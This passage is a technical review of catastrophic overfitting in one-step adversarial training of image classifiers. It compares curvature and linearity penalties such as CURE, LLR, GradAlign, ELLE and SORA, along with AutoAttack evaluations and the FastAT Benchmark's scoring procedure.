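In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern, called a trigger, in the training data so that the network later responds to it with a chosen label. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that one-step training can create something similar by accident. The one-step attack uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. In their account, the network learns to use this information through a separate pathway instead of becoming robust. A multi-step attack such as PGD does not produce the trigger and defeats the network.

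Their first evidence is that collapsed networks were at least as accurate on training images under FGSM as on clean ones. The results on test images are weaker evidence. One collapsed CIFAR-100 network correctly classified 39.40% of clean test images, 47.41% under FGSM, and 52.36% with only the random starting noise added. It may simply have been more accurate under FGSM because it worked better on noisy images, the only kind it had trained on.

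In a second test, Zhao and colleagues targeted the suspected trigger directly by adding a penalty that pushed perturbations away from the average perturbation for their class. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the penalty raised the network's final accuracy under 50-step PGD from 0.00% to 21.00%. This is what the trigger account predicts, although the penalty may also have changed the loss surface in other ways. Their comparison of perturbation directions is harder to reconcile with the account. The directions differed clearly between classes in a stable network but overlapped completely in a collapsed one, where a class-specific trigger should have separated them. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation.

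They also adapted a method for removing backdoors, retraining collapsed networks on clean images for one epoch. When they updated all the weights, later one-step training stayed stable in all three runs. When they updated only the early layers, training collapsed again in all three runs with one training method and in two of three with another. They warn that even a successful repair tends to be temporary, because the conditions that produced the collapse have not changed.

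Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, study images whose loss falls under the training attack, which is meant to raise it. They call these abnormal adversarial examples. The number of these examples and the network's outputs on them both change sharply when collapse begins. Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, describes a feedback loop in which a slightly distorted decision boundary produces a few abnormal examples, and training on them distorts the boundary further, which produces more.

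For plain FGSM, an abnormal example is direct evidence of curvature. The linear approximation always predicts that the loss will rise, so if the loss falls, the linearisation error must be larger than the predicted gain. Abnormal examples are therefore consistent with the curvature explanation, since they are the images on which the loss surface already curves enough for the attack to lower the loss. The feedback loop suggests why a gradual change might suddenly accelerate.

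### Which observations would separate the explanations?

To test whether drift or incentive causes collapse, a researcher could take one checkpoint from shortly before a collapse, continue training it several times with the batches in different orders, and compare how the weights move. If the cause is unbiased drift, the copies should move in unrelated directions, and some might not collapse at all. A systematic push should move them all in a similar direction. Pan's three plain FGSM runs all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, which is weak evidence for a push, but they followed the same learning-rate schedule, which could also have set the timing of a random drift.

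Under the trigger account, the perturbations should also work on other images. To test this, one could average a collapsed network's perturbations for one class, add the average to images of other classes, and check whether the network assigns those images to the first class more often than it does after adding random noise of the same size. If the perturbations are harmless only because FGSM picks the wrong direction, they should not cause this increase.

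Another possible test is to locate the damage in the weights. Zhao and colleagues found unusually large weights in collapsed networks and suspect that these form the separate pathway. Pan's results suggest that the damage is more spread out. Restoring the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. But the two papers selected weights differently, so restoring the unusually large weights instead would be a fairer test.

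Whether curvature is a cause or a symptom depends on the stage of the collapse. If the loss surface had stayed nearly linear within the radius, FGSM would have remained close to the worst case, and a network that resisted FGSM could not have had a high loss under PGD. Strong curvature is therefore necessary for the failure. It also appears early enough to be a cause, since Pan saw the attack directions diverge before robustness fell.

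But the curvature needs an explanation, and moderate curvature is not enough to produce collapse. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, curvature also rose early in PGD training, but no collapse followed. PGD's later gradients can still lead it to the peaks, so training can lower them. In FGSM training, once the full step overshoots a peak, no update acts on that peak directly, and the next attack is likely to overshoot it again. On this reading, curvature first rises because of what the network is learning, then contributes to collapse once it is strong enough to make the training attack ineffective.

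## Do penalties on curvature or non-linearity close the gap between one step and many?

Penalties on curvature or non-linearity make a loss surface smoother and can give a network real robustness, but there is little direct evidence that they narrow the gap between one-step and many-step attacks. The two best-known penalties, CURE and LLR, date from 2018 and 2019, and the main tests in both papers start with a 20-step attack. A later test on handwritten digits compared one-step FGSM with many-step PGD, and the gap was slightly wider for LLR than for ordinary adversarial training.

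Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that researchers first proposed these penalties as an alternative to adversarial training. The network learns its labels from clean images only, so any robustness has to come from the penalty.

### CURE: penalising a change in the gradient

Adversarial training lowers curvature, but this does not show that low curvature makes a network robust, because some other change could cause both. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether it does by penalising curvature directly, a method they call CURE (curvature regularization).

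Ideally the penalty would cover curvature in every direction. Each direction requires another gradient, however, and only a few eigenvalues of the input Hessian are large, so most random directions would be wasted. CURE uses a single direction, that of the FGSM step, scaled to length 1:

$$z = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x))}{\|\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x))\|_2}$$

Training then minimises

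$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x \ell(x+hz) - \nabla_x \ell(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For each image, the method computes the gradient, moves a distance h along z, computes the gradient again, and penalises the squared length of the difference. Using the gradient itself for z, instead of its signs, gave almost identical results.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned normally trained networks with this objective for 20 epochs, raising h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. The paper gives its pixel scale as 0 to 255, which would make an h of 1.5 about 300 times shorter than an FGSM step. On a scale of 0 to 1, the same h would move every entry of a CIFAR-10 image by 6.9/255, almost the full attack radius. The 0 to 1 scale fits better with the paper's stated aim of capturing how the gradient varies across a neighbourhood.

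The results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 20-step PGD as the attack:

| Training | Clean, ResNet-18 | Clean, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | PGD, ResNet-18 | PGD, Wide-ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

Extending PGD to 100 steps lowered the larger CURE network's accuracy only to 41.1%. Accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, which estimates its attack direction from loss values instead of gradients. Curvature fell steadily during fine-tuning as robust accuracy rose. The penalty covers only one direction per image, but estimated curvature over 100 random directions also fell.

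This is good evidence that low curvature contributes to robustness, because nothing else in the training objective encourages robustness. But low curvature does not seem to account for all the robustness that adversarial training provides. The CURE ResNet-18 had a curvature profile very similar to that of an adversarially fine-tuned one, yet CURE was 7.4 points less robust than adversarial training on that architecture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may have effects beyond second-order curvature, or that they had not found the best values for h and the penalty's strength.

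### LLR: searching for the worst non-linearity

CURE can miss curvature that lies away from the FGSM direction. Suppose an image has two pixels, the attacker can change them by a and b, each between −1 and 1, and the loss is

$$\ell(a,b) = 0.5 + 0.2a + 0.2b + \tfrac{1}{4}(a-b)^2$$

Both gradient entries at the image are 0.2, so FGSM moves to (1, 1), where the loss is 0.9. The gradient stays the same along this path because a and b remain equal. CURE's penalty is therefore zero, and PGD started from the image also stops at (1, 1). Both attacks miss the higher loss of 1.5 at (1, −1).

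The local linearity regulariser (LLR) of Qin and colleagues searches the whole box for the point where the linear approximation is furthest from the actual loss. In this example, the linearisation error is ¼(a − b)², which reaches its maximum of 1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The search finds one of these corners from any starting point where a and b differ.

If δ_LLR is the perturbation with the greatest error, the full objective is

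$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x) + \mu\,\big|\delta_{\text{LLR}}\cdot\nabla_x \ell(x)\big|$$

The two penalties correspond to the two terms in Proposition 4.1, which bounds the damage an attack can do. For each batch, training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random perturbation from the box for each image.
2. Take a fixed number of gradient steps that increase the linearisation error, returning to the box after each.
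3. Compute the clean loss, the error at the perturbation found, and the change in loss that the gradient predicts there.
4. Update the weights to reduce the weighted sum of these three quantities.

The penalties require a smooth loss, so Qin and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eˣ), which has a similar shape but no kink. They also increased the radius gradually over the first 15 epochs on CIFAR-10.

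The gradient term is harder to justify than the error term. A reviewer of Qin and colleagues' paper pointed out that the aim is to limit the gradient's effect for every perturbation, which suggests penalising the size of the gradient. LLR penalises the gradient's effect only at the point of greatest error. In the two-pixel example that point is (1, −1), where the two gradient entries cancel and the gradient term is zero, even though FGSM raises the loss by 0.4.

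The term still helped in practice. On a CIFAR-10 Wide-ResNet-28-8, adding it to the error penalty raised robust accuracy under the strongest attack from 49.38% to 51.13%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the term raised robust accuracy from 41.30% to 47.00%. Clean accuracy improved in both cases.

Qin and colleagues had argued that a low γ would be enough on its own, and the appendix of their paper helps explain why it was not quite enough. For cross-entropy, if a quadratic approximation based on the curvature of the softmax is accurate, then

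$$|\delta\cdot\nabla_x \ell(x)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\gamma}{p}}$$

where p is the probability of the true class. With p = 0.9, a γ of 0.1 still allows the gradient to contribute 0.47 to the loss. Bringing that limit down to 0.1 would require a γ of 0.0045. Because of the square root, training has to reduce the error a great deal to force a modest reduction in the gradient term.

Another reviewer asked why minimising an upper bound on the damage should work better than PGD training, which tries to minimise the damage itself. Qin and colleagues replied that, in their experiments, the search for non-linearity needed fewer steps than the search for adversarial examples.

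### What two inner steps achieved

To test this, Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with one or two inner steps, and for LLR they used only the error penalty. Their strongest attack was the class-by-class attack described earlier.

| Training | Inner steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1 | 88.45% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 76.63% | 0.00% |
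| LLR | 1 | 93.03% | 1.60% |
| LLR | 2 | 90.46% | 44.50% |

With two steps, LLR also produced values of γ on test images similar to those from 20-step adversarial training, but it failed almost completely with one. The penalty can only correct non-linearity that its search finds, so it too depends on a good enough search.

Two steps is a particularly unfavourable setting for adversarial training. In the earlier experiment by Qin and colleagues on a slightly wider network, going from two steps to four raised adversarial training's robust accuracy from 0.0% to 45.91%. That is about the same as two-step LLR, although LLR kept a higher clean accuracy.

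The comparison on ImageNet used two inner steps for LLR and 30 for adversarial training. At 4/255, the LLR network scored 47.00% under a strong attack on the margin between logits, and the adversarially trained network scored 39.70%. On clean images, they scored 72.70% and 69.20%. The test covered 1,000 images, so the difference in robust accuracy is about three times its sampling error. At 16/255, the LLR network had no such advantage, and both networks scored around 6%.

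Training on 128 TPU cores took 7 hours for LLR and 36 for adversarial training. That fivefold speedup depends on comparing LLR with 30-step adversarial training, which needs about 31 forward and backward passes per batch. At the same rate, 7 hours is enough for six passes per batch, or five-step adversarial training. Qin and colleagues did not report a five-step network on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that one might have worked, though ImageNet training may need more steps.

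LLR's best CIFAR-10 results also took more than two steps. It reached 51.13% on Wide-ResNet-28-8 with ten steps and 52.81% on the deeper Wide-ResNet-40-8 with fifteen. The second result matched the best published in 2019. At those settings, LLR's advantage is more in accuracy than in training speed.

### Does linearity explain the small gap between attacks?

Qin and colleagues also found that strengthening the attack lowered accuracy less for LLR networks than for adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-10, moving from a weaker attack on the margin to the class-by-class attack lowered accuracy by 2.18 points for LLR, from 53.32% to 51.14%, and by 5.64 points for adversarial training, from 54.43% to 48.79%. They suggested this was because LLR makes the loss more linear.

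If that explanation is right, the gap between one-step and many-step attacks should be small. Their experiments did not measure this gap, since even the "weak" attack in their main table, FGSM-20, takes 20 steps.

The same table gives a reason to doubt that linearity explains the result. It includes TRADES, a many-step method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. TRADES trains on clean images and adds a penalty on the difference between the network's output on a clean image and its output on an attacked version. It uses a many-step search to find the perturbation that changes the output most, and contains no explicit penalty on curvature or linearisation error. All four networks below are Wide-ResNet-28-8 with softplus units, tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

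| Training | 20-step signed attack | Strong attack on the margin | Class-by-class attack | Total drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% | 7.97 |
| CURE | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% | 3.13 |
| LLR | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% | 3.11 |
| TRADES | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% | 2.15 |

TRADES does not penalise non-linearity, yet it had the smallest drop, including on Wide-ResNet-40-8, where the drop was 2.50 points against 3.63 for LLR. TRADES may smooth the surface indirectly, since a network whose outputs barely change within the box also has a small linearisation error. A small drop between these attacks therefore does not show that a network was trained with an explicit linearity penalty.

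Most of the drop for adversarial training, 5.17 of its 7.97 points, came from switching to the class-by-class attack. That switch changes the attack's objective, so it can lower a network's accuracy even if the logits are exactly linear. The drop also varies between adversarially trained networks. The one published by Mądry and colleagues lost only 4.35 points between the same two attacks.

Qin and colleagues mention one weaker test, with DeepFool, which left accuracies of 64.29% for adversarial training, 58.73% for CURE, 63.4% for TRADES and 65.87% for LLR. For all four methods, these are 12.9 to 15.5 points higher than the accuracies under the class-by-class attack, whichever of the two architectures is used for comparison. The gaps for the two linearity penalties, CURE and LLR, are similar to those for the other two methods.

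A reviewer suspected that Qin and colleagues had not chosen the most robust setting for TRADES, which can trade clean accuracy for robustness. Its clean accuracy in their table was 87% to 88%, higher than the 84% to 85% usual in other papers. A published TRADES network with a different architecture supports this suspicion. It scored 84.91% on clean images and 52.58% under the class-by-class attack, almost the same robust accuracy as the best LLR network.

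### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the published networks. APGD-CE is its many-step attack on cross-entropy.

| Network | Originally reported | APGD-CE alone | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.84% |
| CURE, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 41.4% | 41.72% | 38.50% |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 36.65% | 33.70% |
| TRADES, radius 0.031 | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.08% |
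| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |

LLR is the only one of 49 cases in which AutoAttack did not lower the reported accuracy. Qin and colleagues had already used a very thorough attack, with 180 restarts in total and 200 steps in each. LLR's accuracy of 52.84% under AutoAttack confirms that its robustness is real, but TRADES is just as robust at a radius only about 1% smaller. CURE lost two to three points from its reported figures but remained far more robust than an ordinary network.

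These results do not suggest that the penalties merely hid adversarial examples from gradients. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left the larger CURE network with 47.69% accuracy, above the 41.72% under APGD-CE. The version of APGD that targets wrong classes one at a time reached 38.50% by itself, so a better target accounts for all of the further drop.

The penalties also do not guarantee that a cross-entropy attack lowers accuracy nearly as much as the full set of attacks. Adding the other attacks to APGD-CE lowered accuracy by a further 2.9 points for LLR and 3.2 for the larger CURE network, compared with 2.2 for TRADES and 0.7 for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

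### Penalising steepness instead of bending

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization*, proposed a penalty that includes an actual comparison of one step with many. Local flatness regularisation, or LFR, penalises the steepest gradient anywhere in the box:

$$G(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\nabla_x \ell(x+\delta)\|_1$$

It adds λG(x) to the clean loss. This limits an attack because G bounds how steeply the loss can rise along a straight line from the image to any point in the box, so the loss rises by at most εG. In the two-pixel example, where ε is 1, the steepest gradients are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and G is 2.0. The bound is therefore 2.0, although the true maximum rise is 1.0.

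With a search radius of zero, LFR reduces to a simpler penalty on the gradient at the image alone. Xu and colleagues show that FGSM training is also equivalent to this penalty if one ignores terms of order ε² and above. Curvature enters through those terms, so the equivalence fails when the loss surface is curved.

They tested LFR on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, with 40 steps for PGD:

| Training | FGSM | PGD | Gap in points |
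|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.69% | 2.04% | 31.65 |
| Adversarial | 97.26% | 95.37% | 1.89 |
| TRADES | 97.54% | 95.71% | 1.83 |
| LLR | 97.94% | 95.63% | 2.31 |
| LFR | 98.14% | 96.82% | 1.32 |

All four defences removed most of the gap. LLR, the only one designed to make the loss linear, had the widest remaining gap, and LFR, which targets steepness, had the narrowest. The difference between LLR and adversarial training is 0.42 points, or 42 of the 10,000 test images, and could easily come from variation between training runs. Xu and colleagues also used the LLR penalty weights that Qin and colleagues had chosen for CIFAR-10, which may not suit MNIST.

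PGD is also an unreliable measure of worst-case accuracy on this dataset. Croce and Hein tested a published TRADES network for MNIST with AutoAttack and found 92.81% accuracy, down from the reported 95.60%. Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 92.97%, lower than any of the gradient-based attacks did. So even when FGSM and PGD give similar accuracy on MNIST, there may be adversarial examples that both miss.

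Xu and colleagues conclude that flatness matters for robustness and linearity does not. Their most direct evidence is a set of plots around two digits, in which the loss of an LFR network looks flat rather than linear. But such plots cannot easily separate flatness from linearity. If the gradient never exceeds G in the box, the actual change in loss and its linear prediction are each at most εG, so the linearisation error is at most 2εG. A flat enough surface is therefore nearly linear in absolute terms, even if the remaining ripples point FGSM in the wrong direction.

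One-step training offers some support for the narrower claim that a network does not need high linearity. In *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, Sivashankar (2021) used a simple network to show that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but is not necessary.

### A curvature penalty on attacked images

CURE applies its penalty while the network learns from clean images. Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, added a similar penalty to FGSM training:

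$$\ell(x+\varepsilon s) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x \ell(x+\varepsilon s) - \nabla_x \ell(x)\big\|_2, \qquad s = \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x))$$

The penalty compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at the end of the full FGSM step. This is close to CURE with a large h, except that it does not square the length of the difference. The more important change is in the first term, which also trains the network on the attacked image.

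Huang and colleagues reasoned that if the gradient barely changes along the FGSM direction, FGSM and PGD will produce nearly the same perturbations, and so nearly the same training data. They found that curvature in this direction stayed low during PGD training but rose sharply during FGSM training when robustness collapsed.

With the penalty, their CIFAR-10 networks were more accurate than a PGD-trained network under both FGSM and 20-step PGD. This is a gain in robustness, but it does not necessarily mean a smaller gap between accuracy under the two attacks. They trained with radii of 8/255, 9/255 and 10/255, and accuracy under PGD rose with the training radius. They also tested CURE on MNIST, where it did clearly worse than PGD training under every attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found a smaller disadvantage for CURE on CIFAR-10.

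The penalty reduces training time by less than it reduces the number of forward and backward passes. Huang and colleagues count three passes for their perturbation and penalty, compared with 20 for the PGD attack, but 50 epochs on ResNet-18 took 106 minutes with the penalty and 214 with PGD training. One likely reason is that updating the weights requires differentiating through a gradient, which takes more computation than an ordinary pass. If PGD training time is proportional to its number of passes, training with about nine PGD steps would also take 106 minutes, so the penalty would save little or no time compared with the seven-step or ten-step training that many researchers use.

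### The learning rate as an indirect penalty

Ordinary training settings can also affect the curvature of the input surface. Zimmer and Karame trained networks at different learning rates and computed the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian for 100 CIFAR-10 images. Lower learning rates produced larger eigenvalues, meaning a less smooth surface.

These networks were trained on clean images with stochastic gradient descent, and the paper uses adversarial training only as a defence for comparison. The result therefore does not show that lowering the learning rate would make an adversarially trained network rougher.

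The effect on robustness depended on the attack. For a single ResNet-18, raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.1 increased accuracy from 13% to 26% under Square Attack with a limit of 500 queries. But it reduced accuracy from 48% to zero under perturbations built on other networks. Zimmer and Karame had predicted this trade-off for smoother models. Neither test compares one gradient step with many.

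Higher confidence can by itself lower the measured curvature, so it could account for some of the change. The network trained at the higher rate may have been more confident, since it classified 95% of clean images correctly, compared with 83% for the network trained at the lower rate.

Zimmer and Karame argue that a low learning rate lets training settle where the weight surface is sharper, and that this sharpness carries over to the input surface. That link may not hold in adversarial training, which can sharpen the weight surface while smoothing the input surface.

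## Can a smoothness penalty make one-step training reliable?

A penalty on non-linearity can keep one-step training from collapsing, but the penalties proposed so far have failed on some networks and datasets. On CIFAR-10, adding strong noise to the training images without a penalty works about as well and takes roughly a third of the time. The penalties also do not make FGSM a better substitute for PGD. In the 2026 experiments that report both attacks, networks trained with a linearity penalty show a wider gap between FGSM and PGD results than networks trained with noise.

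### GradAlign: keeping the gradient's direction steady

CURE and LLR rely on their penalties for all of a network's robustness. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, leaves that job to adversarial training. Its penalty only has to keep the loss surface straight enough for FGSM to go on finding harmful perturbations. With δ_F as the FGSM perturbation and η as a random point in the box, training minimises

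$$\ell(x+\delta_F) + \lambda\,\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x),\, \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket is one minus the gradient alignment. Because it uses a cosine, a network cannot reduce it just by making its gradients smaller. If the two gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 2), their cosine is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2. Shrinking both gradients tenfold leaves this penalty unchanged but reduces CURE's penalty, the squared length of the difference, from 2 to 0.02.

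Unlike LLR, GradAlign also doesn't have to search for the worst point. A very small network shows why a random point can be enough. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a single convolutional layer with four filters using FGSM, and it collapsed the same way a deep network does. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse.

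The input gradient of such a network depends on which patches of the image its filters respond to. If a filter responds to 10 patches of a clean image and 50 patches after a little noise is added, with only 5 patches in both sets, the cosine between the two gradients is 5/√(10 × 50), or 0.22, assuming equal weights. A little random noise is therefore enough to reveal this kind of bending. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

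With the penalty, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at any tested radius, even over 200 epochs, and it matched ten-step PGD training in clean accuracy. But up to a radius of 6/255, every fast method did about equally well, so the penalty did not help. It was also unnecessary on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, where plain FGSM training did not collapse.

GradAlign's penalty made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM. The penalty contains gradients with respect to the pixels, so reducing it requires differentiating those gradients with respect to the weights, which is called double backpropagation. FGSM needs two forward and backward passes per batch. If time is proportional to the number of passes, GradAlign takes as long as six passes, which is enough for five-step PGD training.

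### Is a random start just a shorter attack?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw GradAlign as a replacement for random starts, which they thought helped mainly by shortening the perturbation. They calculated the effect exactly. For a start drawn uniformly from the box, a step of size α and a final clip to the radius ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

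At a radius of 8/255 and the recommended step of 10/255, this comes to 7.1/255. With a step of 16/255, it is 8/255, the same as for plain FGSM.

If length is what matters, plain FGSM with a shorter step should do as well as a random start. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with five seeds, stopping each run early so that a collapse would not affect the results. The shorter step gave nearly all of the benefit of a random start. Accuracy under 50-step PGD was 36.35% with the full FGSM step, 45.35% with a step of 7/255 and no randomness, and 45.60% with a random start.

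N-FGSM is a counterexample to the wider claim that training stays stable because perturbations are short. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) treat the noise as data augmentation instead of part of the attack, so they allow noise as large as 2ε and don't clip the result of the FGSM step back to within ε of the original image.

Clipping would undo much of the attack. If the radius is 8 units and the noise has added 14 to a pixel, clipping the noise alone would give 8. If the attack then adds 8, clipping reduces the total from 22 to 8, so the attack has contributed nothing. If the attack subtracts 8, the total is 6, only 2 less than the clipped noise. Without clipping, the attack always contributes its full 8 units. De Jorge and colleagues found that clipping significantly reduced robustness, and more so with stronger noise.

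De Jorge and colleagues report that N-FGSM avoids collapse and matches or exceeds GradAlign's robustness, even though its perturbations are much longer than FGSM's. If the direction of the step is independent of the noise, the root-mean-square change per pixel is ε√(7/3), or about 12.2/255 at a radius of 8/255. Shorter perturbations therefore can't explain why N-FGSM avoids collapse. This is true even when the perturbation is measured from the noisy image, where the method computes the gradient, because that distance is 8/255, the same as for plain FGSM.

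Shortening the perturbation is therefore only one way to delay a collapse. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss surface after training and found that N-FGSM, like GradAlign, left it undistorted. They suggest that strong noise implicitly smooths the surface. This would fit earlier theory linking noise to a limit on how fast a function can change, but they leave the question open.

### ELLE: comparing losses instead of gradients

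ELLE, which Rocamora, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the idea of a linearity penalty but avoids double backpropagation. It draws two random points a and b from the box around the image, and a third point c = (1 − t)a + tb on the line between them. The penalty is

$$\big[\ell(c) - (1-t)\,\ell(a) - t\,\ell(b)\big]^2$$

If the loss is linear, its value at c is the weighted average of its values at a and b, so the penalty is zero. If the loss is quadratic with Hessian H, the bracket has magnitude ½t(1 − t)|(b − a)ᵀH(b − a)|. ELLE therefore measures curvature along a random line using only loss values, and training can reduce this curvature with an ordinary backward pass.

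Because the estimate uses random directions, it tends to understate how much the surface bends along the direction of the attack, a weakness GradAlign shares. The penalty also depends on the scale of the loss, unlike GradAlign's, so its strength must be tuned to the network. According to *SORA*, the penalty's designers recommend multiplying it by 4,000 to 20,000. On Wide-ResNets, *SORA* found that the penalty could reach about 10²⁰, causing numerical overflow that disrupted training.

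*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* penalises the linearisation error and also scales the attack's step size. Sivashankar tested how a penalty that pushes the weight matrices towards orthogonality affects local linearity.

### SORA and the quadratic upper bound

SORA adapts the training attack to the surface instead of penalising the surface. One-step training already computes a gradient at the random start, for the attack, and another at the attacked image, for the weight update. Comparing them shows how the slope changes along the attack. Let v be the slope at the attacked image divided by the slope at the start, so that v is 1 if the loss is linear. *SORA* keeps a running average of v and limits the next batch's step to

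$$\alpha^* = \min\Big(2\varepsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

when v is below 1, and to 2ε otherwise. At a radius of 8/255, a slope that falls by half gives a limit of about 10/255. Each pixel then moves by a random amount between zero and the limit. As in N-FGSM, nothing clips the total change back to ε. On CIFAR-10 the limit stayed at 2ε almost throughout, so SORA in practice trained with random step sizes there. The adaptation mattered on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. Without the adaptive step, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.56% to 17.23%.

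The quadratic upper bound, or QUB, changes the loss used for training and works with any attack. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, start from the fact that cross-entropy is convex in the logits, with a curvature of at most ½. If f is the vector of logits at the clean image, Δ its change under the attack, p the vector of predicted probabilities and y the vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, then

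$$\ell(x+\delta) \le \ell(x) + \Delta^{\top}(p-y) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|\Delta\|_2^2$$

Training minimises the right-hand side of the inequality, which is an upper bound on the loss under attack. For example, if two classes have logits of 1 and −1, an attack that swaps the logits raises the loss from 0.13 to 2.13, which is below the bound of 2.60. The extra terms in the bound penalise changes in the logits and don't require a second derivative.

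On CIFAR-10, QUB raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.17% to 47.00% for N-FGSM, from 45.75% to 47.33% for GradAlign and from 48.33% to 49.91% for ten-step PGD training. It also reduced the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 1,000 test images. This reduction does not prove that the surface is straighter, because penalising changes in the logits also favours smaller logits, and the eigenvalues depend on the scale of the logits.

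QUB made one method worse, lowering the AutoAttack accuracy of FGSM with a random start from 43.34% to 38.48%. You and Lee attribute the drop to the poor perturbations that this attack produces, and the formula supports this explanation. The bound covers only the perturbation that the attack supplies, so if that perturbation is harmless, training against the bound does not protect the network from a harmful one elsewhere in the box.

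### The FastAT Benchmark

Papers on fast training usually differ in the networks, schedules and numbers of epochs they use. The *FastAT Benchmark* of April 2026 reimplements over twenty methods in one codebase and trains each for 100 epochs with three random seeds. It uses one architecture per dataset, ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the closely related PreActResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet, and allows no extra training data.

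The table gives mean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The PGD and one-step networks all use a running average of their weights. LIET, a one-step method from 2025, removes information about the label during training. SSAT is Kim, Lee and Lee's method of choosing a step size for each image.

| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36% | 55.05% | 54.17% | 50.49% |
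| GradAlign | 79.39% | 53.57% | 52.87% | 47.99% |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 53.64% | 53.07% | 47.77% |
| LIET | 80.68% | 56.69% | 55.97% | 49.99% |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 50.74% | 47.19% | 32.46% |
| SSAT | 84.80% | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33% |

For the first four methods, forty extra PGD steps lower accuracy by less than one point. Switching from PGD-50 to AutoAttack lowers it by another 3.7 to 6.0 points. An evaluator who only added steps would see accuracy level off and might wrongly conclude that few adversarial examples remained. The switch also reverses the order of LIET and PGD training. LIET leads by 1.8 points under PGD-50 but trails by 0.5 under AutoAttack.

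The *FastAT Benchmark* states in its abstract that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, no one-step method beats the PGD network with averaged weights, though LIET and two others come within about 0.6 points. GradAlign and N-FGSM both beat the PGD network without averaging, which scores only 44.33%, but that comparison is unfair if, as the paper states, the one-step networks used averaging.

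ELLE's three runs averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, so their scores could not have been similar. If two runs scored alike, they reached about 47% and the third about 3%. One high run and two low ones would require a score above 60%, far beyond anything else in the table. The same calculation on the other columns puts the third run at about 47% under PGD-10 and 37% under PGD-50. Under PGD-10, that network would have looked only slightly weaker than the other two, even though it had almost no robustness.

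SSAT fails differently. Its standard deviation under AutoAttack is only 1.55 points, so all three runs lost about 13 points of accuracy between PGD-50 and AutoAttack. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 10 to 50 did not reveal this weakness, since it lowered accuracy by less than a point.

### What the benchmark's procedure can hide

The *FastAT Benchmark* reports the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on a held-out part of the training data, so a run that collapses is scored on a checkpoint from before the collapse. Plain FGSM training scores 37.28% under AutoAttack in this benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.30 points. In the experiments of *SORA*, it scored 0.00% on the same dataset and architecture. The benchmark's score may therefore come from checkpoints saved before a collapse. The low clean accuracy of 69.17% also suggests an early checkpoint.

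The *FastAT Benchmark* measures training stability by the standard deviation across seeds, but with this selection rule a method can collapse in every run and still look stable. The rule can also choose a network that resists PGD-10 but few other attacks, as it seems to have done with ELLE's third run.

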